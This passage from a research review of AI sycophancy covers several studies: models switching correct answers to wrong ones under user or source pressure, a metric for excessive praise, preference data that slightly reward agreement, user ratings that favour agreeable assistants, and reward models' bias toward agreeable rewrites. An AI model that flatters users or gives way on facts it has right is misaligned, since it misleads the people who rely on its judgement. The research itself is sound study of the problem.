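$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid s,u)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s,u)}=\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid u)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid u)}\times\frac{P(s\mid \text{correct})}{P(s\mid \text{wrong})}$$

The first fraction on the right reflects the user's expertise, and the second reflects the result of the check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that professors get proofs of a certain kind right 90% of the time and students 50%. An "80% reliable" check passes 80% of correct proofs and fails 80% of wrong ones.

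| Chance that the proof is correct | Professor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 90% | 50% |
| After passing an 80% reliable check | 97% | 80% |
| After failing an 80% reliable check | 69% | 20% |
| After passing a 99% reliable check | 99.9% | 99% |
| After failing a 99% reliable check | 8% | 1% |

The evidential view and the strict view conflict in the third row. The same pages have failed the same check, yet the judge should still think the professor's proof is probably right and the student's is probably wrong. With the better check the two verdicts agree, and with a perfect check the professor's advantage would vanish. Expertise is therefore weaker evidence when the judge can check the work, so as a model gets better at checking proofs, its verdicts should depend less on who wrote them.

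An assistant has little reason to let a poet's identity affect its feedback on a twelve-line poem, because everything a reader needs is on the page. Knowing how experienced the poet is could help the assistant guess whether a break in the metre was deliberate or a mistake, but a magazine's readers will have only the line itself.

The calculation also applies to any other group with a different success rate. If women's proofs in some archive had been right less often than men's, the calculation would count against a woman's proof. Counting expertise but not sex requires a reason from outside the formula, perhaps that expertise consists in being able to do the work.

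An assistant can avoid much of the dispute by reporting what it checked. It can tell both users, "Steps one to nine hold, and I couldn't verify step ten." The user's expertise then affects only how confident the assistant should be about step ten.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models treat what a user says as evidence. They took multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly, added a claim in favour of the wrong option that another model had judged most plausible, and varied who made the claim. All four models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) switched to the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. When the prompt stated how often a source had been right in the past, the models followed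 sources with better records more often. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's.

Weighing evidence explains those results better than simply trying to please the user does. Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. But an unsupported claim shifted the answers more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, so the user's claims get some extra weight that the evidence doesn't explain.

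None of this makes the deference correct. The models had already found the right answers, so according to the reply above, a bare assertion should have counted for little, though a model can answer correctly without being sure. Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is excessive updating, in which a model gives an assertion more weight than it deserves.

They worry that a cure for sycophancy could make models stubborn. In a further comparison, the model had first got half the questions wrong, and on those the added claim gave the right answer. Opus 5 looks much better than Sonnet 5 if judged only by how often it adopted the user's suggestion (21% against 78%), but it also adopted a credible source's suggestion far less often (27% against 98%). Prompts and other simple interventions against sycophancy lowered both rates, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87 for the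 frontier models.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared cause inside two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They found 1,000 weights, about one in ten million of those eligible, that supported giving way to the user, and set them to zero. The models gave way less and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. They also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources, although the researchers had not used such corrections to choose the weights. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with new examples. Giving way to the user and accepting credible corrections therefore depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

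Shapira and colleagues leave open how much a user's claimed expertise should count, since it depends on the system's role and on the stakes. Their experiments concern factual questions, and they found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces overly positive feedback on a user's work. An assistant could weigh a professor's claim about chemistry sensibly and still praise the professor's poem too highly.

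### Praise measured against expectations

A teacher who says "brilliant!" when a five-year-old adds two numbers is comparing the child with other five-year-olds. She isn't lying about the sum or claiming that the child is a mathematician. On the expectation view, praise is excessive when it is more than the performance deserves, given what one could expect of that person.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, turned this view into a measure called SyPr. It starts from the quality of the user's contribution, $V$, and the user's expected ability, $E$, both between 0 and 1. Relative performance is the difference:

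$$\Delta = V - E$$

Warranted praise rises with relative performance but levels off, because even a great surprise justifies only so much enthusiasm. For each kind of praise $t$,

$$W_t = \alpha_t\,\sigma(\beta_{t0} + \beta_{t\Delta}\,\Delta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The three kinds are praise of the person ("you're brilliant"), of the process ("you thought this through carefully") and of the outcome ("that's a strong argument"). A language model scores the intensity of each sentence of praise from 0 to 1, and the scores for each kind add up to the observed praise $P_t$. Excess praise and the final score are

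$$X_t = \max(0,\ P_t - W_t), \qquad \text{SyPr} = \sum_t \lambda_t X_t$$

with a weight $\lambda_t$ for each kind. Vennemeyer and colleagues fitted the constants to their own judgements of whether praise in a set of responses was excessive. All three kinds ended up with the same function, $W = 3.2154\,\sigma(-1.3351 + 4.2306\,\Delta)$.

Suppose a child and an engineer answer the same arithmetic problem, and the child would be expected to get 10% of such problems right and the engineer 95%. These two percentages are invented, but the function is the fitted one. Both users get the same reply, which includes two enthusiastic sentences about the answer. Each sentence scores 0.75, so the observed outcome praise is 1.5.

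| | $\Delta$ | Warranted praise | Excess praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, right answer | 0.90 | 2.97 | 0 |
| Engineer, right answer | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Child, wrong answer | −0.10 | 0.47 | 1.03 |
| Engineer, wrong answer | −0.95 | 0.02 | 1.48 |

When a child and an engineer receive the same praise for the same right answer, SyPr counts none of it as excess for the child but nearly half as excess for the engineer. A test that swaps the child for the engineer but keeps the answer fixed would count any drop in praise as bias, whereas SyPr requires a drop. A model that praised both equally would therefore pass the swap test but fail SyPr.

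Quality enters the fitted function only through $\Delta$. Someone expected to get everything wrong who does so has a $\Delta$ of zero, as does someone expected to get everything right who succeeds, so both warrant 0.67. That may suit encouragement, but it can't be used to judge the work, because a wrong answer and a right one would get the same mark. Each kind of praise also has its own allowance. If one of the engineer's two enthusiastic sentences had praised his method instead of his answer, neither kind would have exceeded 0.79 and the excess would be zero.

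SyPr also doesn't detect unfairly withheld praise. Since excess can't fall below zero, a model that gave men exactly the praise they had earned and women none would get a perfect score.

To apply the measure, Vennemeyer and colleagues crossed the quality of contributions with the identity of users. This is the design of the earlier worked example, applied to assistants' replies instead of reward scores. Users submitted moral arguments, pseudo-profound philosophical or corporate statements, or answers to school mathematics, chemistry and economics questions. The users included children, teachers, engineers and professors. Some stated their identity, others revealed it in conversation, and some had a record of right and wrong answers. Half the prompts ended with "What do you think?" These variations produced 13,200 test cases.

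SyPr detected excessive praise in 15.1% of responses from GPT-5.4, 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The order of the first two is uncertain, because when Vennemeyer and colleagues labelled 1,000 responses from those two models by hand, GPT-5.4 had the lower rate, at 17.0% against 18.6%. They also report SyPr rates for GPT-5.4 of 15.2% with the closing question and 7.1% without it. If half the responses came from each condition, the overall rate would be about 11%, which is below the reported 15.1%. The other three models' rates do average to their reported totals.

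The contrast between subjects is much larger than any of these discrepancies. Claude's rate was 41.9% on moral reasoning, 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry, and GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% on moral reasoning. The hand labels show the same pattern, with GPT-5.4 at 49.6% on moral reasoning, 0% on economics and 1.0% on chemistry. When an answer is a letter chosen from a list, there is little to praise except that it is right. A shallow moral argument can be called "nuanced" and nobody can refute the praise. Praise for insight was also the kind that most often became excessive.

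The models don't seem to apply the expectation view themselves, either. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's responses into ten groups by how much praise the situation warranted. Warranted praise, summed over the three kinds, rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, but observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87.

It is less certain how far SyPr measures excess that other people would recognise. Two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, labelled responses given only a definition of praise. They agreed modestly with each other and with the researchers about what counted as too much. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.581 between the teachers and averaged 0.454 between each teacher and the researchers, who had reached 0.742 with each other.

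The teachers' labels also give only partial support to the role of expected ability. For a random pair of responses, one labelled excessive by the teachers and one labelled acceptable, SyPr ranks the excessive one higher 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the amount of praise alone. But that gain could come from accounting for answer quality. On the researchers' own labels, a version of SyPr that used quality without expected ability reached 86% and the full version 92%, so expectations did help there. However, the researchers' labelling guidelines gave the example that praise suited to a child might look exaggerated for an expert, which builds into the labels the view that expected ability matters.

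Another problem is that GPT-5.4 estimated the expected abilities from descriptions of the users, so a stereotype about how well a nurse or a farmer does mathematics would become part of the standard for how much praise each deserves.

The feedback "This is excellent for a first-year student, and a magazine would probably reject it" on a student's poem satisfies both the strict view and the expectation view. The first half compares the poem with what one could expect of a first-year student, and the second half would be the same whoever wrote it. The two views conflict when an assistant says only "excellent" and the student has to guess which comparison it made.

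### Tone and verdict

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) separates the manner of a reply from its verdict, using the example of a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge bad. The model can say it understands the appeal and then either point out important flaws or call the poem excellent. Both replies are receptive, a term from social psychology for language that shows thoughtful engagement with another person's view, but only the second is deferential. A model can also be dismissive and independent, by telling the user that the poem is bad and that they are wrong to like it.

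Common measures of sycophancy do not separate manner from verdict. Isley and colleagues took comments from the Reddit forum on personal quarrels, in cases where the top comment blamed the poster. They had a language model rewrite each comment to be more receptive without changing its verdict, and the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. But scores for social sycophancy, which count signs such as validation, indirectness and positivity, rose sharply. The positivity measure comes from Sharma and colleagues' test of feedback on users' work, so a higher score on that test may partly reflect a gentler manner.

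In an experiment, 200 participants rated the receptive rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher for quality than the originals on a seven-point scale. The gain was 1.66 points among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong, so sympathy with the poster doesn't explain it. For comments by language models, which were already more receptive, the gain was only 0.13. The participants also thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the rewrites. However, they weren't the people being criticised, and none of the three questions measured whether a reader had understood the verdict. Understanding matters because criticism too gentle for the poet to notice would have the same effect as flattery.

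To measure deference separately, Isley and colleagues had each model judge the same quarrel twice, once as told by the user and once in a neutral third-person account. A case scores 1 if the model blames the user less in the first version, 0 if it blames the user more, and 0.5 if the blame is the same. An average of 0.5 means the model did not favour the user overall, although errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50.

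Telling a model to be more receptive changed its verdicts. Claude's average rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. Isley and colleagues then had the models judge first and then call a tool to rewrite the response. The responses became much more receptive, while the averages stayed at 0.48 and 0.50. An instruction about tone can therefore change the verdict too, unless the verdict is already fixed.

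Information about the user also has mixed effects. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine frontier models on advice, moral judgement and debate. Personalisation made the models more emotionally attuned to users, but its effect on the models' independence of judgement depended on the role they were playing. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) places sycophancy at the boundary between social alignment and epistemic integrity. A warmer tone for an anxious poet is acceptable as long as the poet still learns that the last stanza doesn't work.

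### Which requests should depend on the user

Whether a user's identity should affect the response also depends on the request. Demir and colleagues sort pairs of requests that differ by race or gender into three categories. A pair is invariant if both users should get the same response, as when a black user and a white user ask for cooking instructions. It is dependent if a correct answer depends on race or gender, as with a request for notable female or male filmmakers. It is agnostic if either approach would be reasonable, as with a request for advice before a blind date.

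Of the 2,582 pairs, 1,737 are invariant, 379 dependent and 466 agnostic. Among the pairs built from health questions, 77% are invariant and only 8% dependent, even though one might expect sex or race to matter often there. A language model assigned the labels under a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts. Under that policy, a positively framed request counts as invariant by default, and to label a pair dependent the model has to cite the specific content that should differ between the two users.

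By these rules, "Is this poem any good?" would be invariant and "Which magazines publish women poets?" would be dependent. Demir and colleagues go further than the strict view and say that users in an invariant pair should also get the same depth, tone and assumed capability. Even in dependent pairs, their standards give a response at most 1 out of 4 for tone if it offers women more reassurance or men more technical detail. An assistant may still reassure a poet who says she is nervous, but it shouldn't assume she needs reassurance because she is a woman.

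Demir and colleagues use the labels to choose which pairs to train on. They acknowledge that the labels rest on contestable claims about when demographic context should matter, and they are withholding their scoring rubrics for that reason. The labels cover only two races and two genders, not expertise, age or profession, where the disagreement is sharper. Under SyPr, praise for a child's sum and praise for an engineer's would be a dependent pair, while on the strict view the verdict on the sum would be invariant.

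## What human preference data reward

Reward models learn from raters' choices, so those choices are the first place to look for a preference for flattery. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or better written. Two of the features were about which response better matched the user's preferences, biases and beliefs, with separate features for stated and implied ones.

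Each comparison became a number $\phi_i$, which was +1 if response A had more of feature $i$, −1 if response B had more, and 0 if they were level. A logistic regression then predicted the crowdworker's choice:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much feature $i$ affects the predicted preference. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a weighted sum of labelled differences in place of the gap between two learned scores. The regression was Bayesian, which means it started with an assumption about the weights and updated it using the data. It assumed that every weight was close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive, so a feature needed support from many comparisons to get a large weight.

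Using only the 23 labels, the regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not been fitted on. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, predicted about 72%.

When two responses were otherwise equal, having more of the strongest feature raised a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. Agreement with the user remained among the strongest features when Sharma and colleagues varied the analysis, though it did not always rank first. Truthfulness also helped a response win. The ranking slightly favors agreement over truthfulness, because the reported effect of agreement combines the weights for stated and implied views, which the regression could not reliably separate, while truthfulness has only one weight.

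"Agreement" is also a broad label. A short answer to a user who asked for one matches the user's preference, but it isn't sycophantic. A more basic limit is that each weight is the same for every prompt. Raters who reward agreement only when the user is right could produce the same average weight as raters who always reward it, but a little less. The regression controls for the truthfulness of the responses, as far as GPT-4 could judge it, but it has no label for whether the user's claim or work was any good.

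### True claims and false ones

Bhattacharjee and colleagues supplied such a label for users' claims. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and kept the conversations in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783 graded instances. Their grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, first judged how valid each claim was, then rated each response's agreeability from 0 (strong challenge) through 3 (neutral) to 6 (explicit validation). Community Alignment raters choose among four responses, so each choice yields three pairs, for a total of 32,891 pairs.

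The main measure is the win-loss margin, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column of the table is a further calculation from the published shares.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin | More agreeable, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
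| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena differ only in how often the two responses tie. When they don't tie, the more agreeable response wins 59% of the time in both. That is close to the 56% ceiling in the 2023 regression, which held other features constant. Two analyses with different graders and methods thus show a real but modest preference for agreement in HH-RLHF.

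Some of this preference for agreeable responses is deserved, because some disagreeable responses challenge sound claims. The grader flagged a response for inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Preferred responses received this flag more often than rejected ones, but only by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred responses also challenged sound claims less often than rejected ones, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively.

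Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally like agreement. The averages support their conclusion, but the simple explanation fits some kinds of conversation well. When a conversation contained an invalid claim and concerned morals or relationships, the margin in Chatbot Arena was +23.4%, the largest they report for any combination of validity and subject. For the same kind of conversation, it was +3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment.

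The user's attitude made a difference too. The grader labelled users as having low openness if they were defensive or wanted validation, and high openness if they invited criticism. Among conversations in which every claim was valid, agreement paid better with the defensive users:

| Margin where all claims were valid | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low openness | +19.3% | +21.8% | +8.6% |
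| High openness | +13.9% | +13.4% | +3.2% |

This is the closest the three datasets come to showing that approval depends on the person when merit is held fixed. It is not a counterfactual test, because defensive users probably also raise different subjects. The figures for invalid claims suggest that inviting criticism can work. In Chatbot Arena, where users themselves vote, those who made an invalid claim but signalled high openness chose the less agreeable response slightly more often, a margin of −3.5%. The corresponding margins in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment were still positive, at +6.7% and +4.1%.

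### Claims about the user's own work

One subject category covers the user's plans, decisions and strategies, along with creative and intellectual work, and would include the poem from the opening example. The table gives this category's margins, including those from a separate analysis of the American raters in Community Alignment, which contains the only published figure for invalid claims.

| Validity | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment | Community Alignment, US raters only |
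|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% | −1.3% |
| Unverifiable | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% | −3.5% |
| Contested | not given | not given | not given | −7.8% |
| Invalid | not given | not given | not given | +7.0% |

In all three full datasets, raters favoured agreement more when the claim was valid than when it was unverifiable, by 6.5, 3.6 and 4.6 points. The unverifiable claims are about private experience. "I spent two years on this novel" is unverifiable however good the novel is, and it is reasonable for a response to accept it. The gap is therefore not a comparison of good work with weak work, and the results for unverifiable claims are little evidence of how raters treat praise for poor work.

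The invalid cases would be more informative, and at face value they are alarming. The American raters leaned towards agreement when the user was wrong (+7.0%) and very slightly against it when the user was right (−1.3%), which is the opposite of what they should do if their preferences follow merit.

However, the figure for invalid claims rests on 186 pairs, which come from about 62 choices because each choice yields three pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be around ten points either way, which puts zero well inside the interval. Neither a theory of merit nor a theory of flattery would predict the order of the four American figures, which are lowest for contested claims and highest for invalid ones.

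Ties also distort the comparison. Most responses agree with a valid claim, so 80% of the valid pairs tie, compared with 50% of the invalid ones, and more ties leave less room for a margin. The same American raters had margins of +10.1% for invalid factual claims and +3.4% for valid ones, which exaggerates how much more they favored agreement when the claim was wrong. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 60% of the time for invalid claims and 59% for valid ones. For the user's own actions and work, the shares are 57% and 47%, so a difference remains, but it is based on very few choices.

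The labels are also coarse. A conversation contains two or more claims on average, and it gets the validity label of its worst claim. It can also have several subject labels. A user who gets a date wrong while describing a sound essay could therefore be counted among the invalid cases about the user's work. The category of the user's work also covers much more than work submitted for comment. It applies to 48% of the conversations in HH-RLHF, 64% in Chatbot Arena and 69% in Community Alignment. Most of these users were presumably mentioning something they had done or planned to do, rather than asking for an assessment of something they had made.

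The grader is itself a language model. On 299 test responses, it matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time on whether agreement was inappropriate, and all 24 of its errors were responses that it flagged and the people did not. It is less reliable at judging whether one response is more agreeable than another, which is the judgment used to calculate the margins. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the same pairs, any two of the three graders gave the same answer only 54–61% of the time. The overall margins still persisted across graders, ranging from 7.1% to 10.6% for HH-RLHF, 8.6% to 10.2% for Chatbot Arena, and 1.5% to 3.4% for Community Alignment.

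Random grading errors would mostly pull these margins towards zero, so the true preference may be somewhat stronger than reported. A systematic error would do more harm. If the grader overrated amateur writing, it would label inflated claims about that writing as valid, and raters who rewarded flattery would appear to be rewarding merit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only for claims that someone can check, not for questions of taste, which include most of what people would want to know about a poem.

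### Warmth and acceptance

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests for social sycophancy, which can occur without an explicit claim from the user. The paper defines it as excessive protection of the user's "face", a sociologist's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. GPT-4o judged whether each response validated the user's feelings or perspective, whether it was indirect where it could have given clear guidance, and whether it accepted the user's framing without question.

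They compared the preferred and rejected responses to 1,445 requests for advice from the LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM datasets, and those in 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF. The table gives the share of responses that showed each behaviour.

| | Advice, preferred | Advice, rejected | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
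| Accepting the framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant, unlike those in framing. Cheng and colleagues infer that training on such data rewards social sycophancy. But framing, which concerns whether the response lets a doubtful premise stand, is the behaviour closest to a verdict, and the preferred responses were no worse on it. Validation and indirectness can be matters of manner, as Isley and colleagues' gentler rewrites showed. Raters who wanted honest criticism put kindly would therefore produce the same pattern in the data as raters who wanted to avoid criticism.

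The advice figures also don't reflect only human judgments, because GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's ratings. This matters less for HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers made the choices and the pattern is the same.

### Rating an assistant after using it

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how much people approved of an assistant as a whole just after talking to it. They made four assistants from GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions. The baseline had no added instructions. The objective assistant put accuracy ahead of agreement, the soft-sycophantic one affirmed the user first and then raised doubts gently, and the hard-sycophantic one agreed with the user regardless of its knowledge.

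The instructions barely affected what the assistants knew, as all four answered 53–54% of neutral test questions correctly. But they greatly affected accuracy on factual questions when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. Final accuracy was then 81.9% for the objective assistant, 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the soft-sycophantic one and 8.7% for the hard-sycophantic one.

Two hundred people then each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the assistants and rated it on five-point scales. The objective assistant averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic one. It also scored lower than the baseline for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). The assistant that was least reliable under pressure was among the best liked, but participants never saw it fail the factual test, so they can't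 be said to have chosen inaccuracy.

Neither sycophantic assistant scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of the three scales. The baseline already agreed with users 72–80% of the time on three tests of opinion, which may have been as much agreement as people wanted.

It isn't clear that participants rated the objective assistant lower because of its independence. Its instructions also told it to be brief, push back directly and skip unnecessary praise, and Naveed and Fain say their design can't separate the effects of tone and judgement. Tone alone could affect ratings considerably, judging by the higher ratings for Isley and colleagues' rewrites.

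Another 198 people did a writing task in which the assistant judged their own work. Each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. For each email, they wrote a first draft alone, asked the assistant for feedback at least twice, and revised the draft themselves, since the assistant was instructed not to rewrite anything. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the first and final drafts from 0 to 5 using an English exam's marking scheme, without being told which assistant had helped or whether a draft was the first or the final one.

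| Assistant | Words added | Gain in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 14.7 | +0.34 |
| Baseline | 8.9 | +0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 6.7 | +0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.8 | +0.24 |

People who got feedback from the objective assistant added more to their emails than people who got feedback from the soft-sycophantic one, but their emails were no better. After adjustment for the quality of the first draft, final grades differed by at most 0.04 points between the baseline and any other assistant. Naveed and Fain suspect that the writing task was too easy to show a difference, and a short complaint about headphones does leave little to improve.

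The writing study comes close to the experiment this subject needs. Participants received feedback of varying frankness on their own writing, which was also graded blind. But they did not rate the feedback, because the session ended once they had submitted their final drafts. The ratings for respect, trust and satisfaction all come from the policy discussions. It is therefore still unknown whether people approve less of an assistant that criticises their own writing, and whether they forgive it when the writing is bad.

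Naveed and Fain also repeated Sharma and colleagues' feedback test on the four assistants. They measured how often adding a sentence made the feedback more positive, excluding ties, so 50% means no effect. For the baseline assistant, the figure was 79.5% with "I wrote" and 45.6% with "I did not write", a difference of 34 points. For the objective assistant, the figures were 64.4% and 48.0%, a difference of 16 points. The objective assistant's feedback depended least on authorship, but people in the other study liked that assistant least. A developer who chose between these assistants by their satisfaction ratings would therefore get feedback that depends more on who wrote the work.

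### Who does the rating

A crowdworker who only imagines having written a poem has less reason than the poet to mind an honest comment. If a personal stake makes people favour praise, the real users of Chatbot Arena should show a stronger preference for agreement than the crowdworkers of HH-RLHF.

The prediction doesn't hold for claims about the user's own actions and work. The margin for valid claims is +11.5% in Chatbot Arena and +15.1% in HH-RLHF, and for unverifiable claims it is +7.9% and +8.6%. The prediction does hold for invalid claims about morals and relationships, where the margin is +23.4% in Chatbot Arena and +3.4% in HH-RLHF. The datasets also diverge as the likely harm from wrongly agreeing with the user goes from low to high, with the margin rising from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena and falling from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF. When a mistake would do damage, people playing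 the part of a user seem to become more careful, while real users seem to want more support.

These contrasts can't be attributed to the user's stake alone. The two responses in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models, which may differ in many ways besides agreeableness, and its users include more defensive people and more people who are wrong. A direct test would ask a poet and a stranger to choose between the same two comments on the poet's work.

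Even raters with no stake in a user's belief sometimes prefer a reply that wrongly agrees with it. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each, paired two replies to a user who believed it. One reply corrected the user and explained the error. The other agreed, and was the most persuasive one found among thousands of attempts by a language model. Five crowdworkers, none of them the user, judged each pair without internet access. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

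A rater with no stake in the work can still reward flattery by failing to notice that it is undeserved. A crowdworker who can't follow a proof can't tell whether "this is rigorous and elegant" is true, and may well prefer it to a dry remark about step ten. Hiring strangers instead of asking authors removes the effect of the author's vanity, but doesn't make the raters any better at judging the work. Raters who have no stake and can also judge the work would avoid both errors, but people who can properly assess a proof or a sonnet are scarcer than crowdworkers.

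Community Alignment has the smallest margins. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that its focus on diverse values may make raters more reflective, and they recommend broader pools of raters as a remedy. The margin was just as small (+0.7%) in the English part of the data, so the range of languages doesn't explain it. The cause could also be the prompts or the responses on offer, because nobody has had the raters of one dataset judge the responses of another.

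### Whether the data show who the user was

None of these results concerns race, gender, profession or rank, and the datasets are poorly suited to studying them. The public HH-RLHF files contain pairs of conversations, and the Chatbot Arena files contain conversations and votes, but neither includes profiles of the people involved. A user may say "I'm a nurse", but the datasets have no matching conversation in which a surgeon makes the same request.

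Community Alignment records each rater's country, which let Bhattacharjee and colleagues pick out the American raters. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links each participant's ratings to a survey of that person's background. Researchers could use PRISM to test whether older people reward validation more than younger people do, or women more than men. Cheng and colleagues pooled it with two other datasets, so their averages don't show whether these groups differ.

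PRISM's participants rate only answers to their own messages, so they have no chance to treat the same work differently because of who made it. Even a difference between groups would therefore not amount to identity bias. If women chose the more flattering response more often than men, they might have a different taste in feedback, or they might have asked about different things and got different answers.

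The participant's background is also stored in a separate file, so a reward model trained on the conversations receives it only where it shows in a message's wording or subject. The model could still pick up a bias from those traces, for instance by learning that the raters of messages in a certain dialect were satisfied with vague encouragement. To find such a bias in the raters' own choices, researchers would have to run the identity swap and the quality swap on human raters.

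## How reward models react to the user

During training, an assistant learns from a reward model's scores, not directly from the raters' choices. The reward model may weaken, copy or exaggerate the raters' modest preference for agreement. It may also react to things that did not affect those choices, such as a word in the prompt that gives the user's race.

Sharma and colleagues ran the first tests in 2023, on the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. They had it score replies to users who held common misconceptions. A reply that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the error usually scored higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time. The agreeing replies were the most persuasive of thousands of attempts, so ordinary flattery would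 probably have scored lower.

Sharma and colleagues also used this reward model for best-of-n selection, once with the user's message unchanged and once with an added instruction to be truthful and set the user's opinion aside. The tasks included feedback on arguments, poems and mathematics solutions. The selected responses were consistently more sycophantic without the instruction than with it. The reward model could evidently score truthful responses higher when the prompt included this instruction, which ordinary prompts lack. Selection without the instruction still reduced some kinds of sycophancy, so this reward model didn't simply favor flattery.

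### Agreeable rewrites

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran a more controlled test on four open reward models trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset. They used 100 questions in which the user expresses an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to validate the user's perspective and mirror the user's language, with an instruction not to overdo it. It then rewrote that version to remove the agreeable language. The test compares the two rewrites, as in Reber and colleagues' double-rewrite method. Three people also judged each pair.

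People preferred the agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time. This suggests that a developer who replaces human raters with an LLM judge could add a preference for agreement that neither the people nor the reward models in the study had.

People and reward models picked the agreeable version at similar rates, but often on different pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, only a little less than the 50% expected if each had independently picked the agreeable version half the time.

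But the human majority is a poor standard here. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement among the three judges as 1 for a unanimous vote and two thirds for a split vote, and the average for sycophancy was 74.1%. Judges voting at random would average 75% if they could not declare a tie. The judges may have had no consistent preference between an agreeable answer and a neutral one, in which case no reward model could have predicted their votes. The 40.6% is therefore weak evidence against the reward models.

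It is also unclear whether the reward models were reacting to the tone of the rewrites or to their conclusions. An answer rewritten to be "more agreeable" could repeat the user's phrasing, concede that the question is fair, and still conclude that modern art takes skill, or it could drop that conclusion along with the neutral tone. The test therefore changes the tone and, to an unknown extent, the conclusion.

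*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also examines whether reward models exaggerate tendencies in their training data. It covers sycophancy, length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's. That is true of the sizes of the correlations, but their signs are opposite, so on average the reward model favored features that people slightly disliked.

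That average is a poor guide to sycophancy, because the reward models chose the agreeable version about as often as people did. Most of the exaggeration seems to come from other features. For example, the reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 20.9% of the time. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data, when only one response contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. A slight imbalance like that can teach a reward model a shortcut, but nothing in the study suggests that these four models learned to use agreement as one.

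### Right and wrong suggestions

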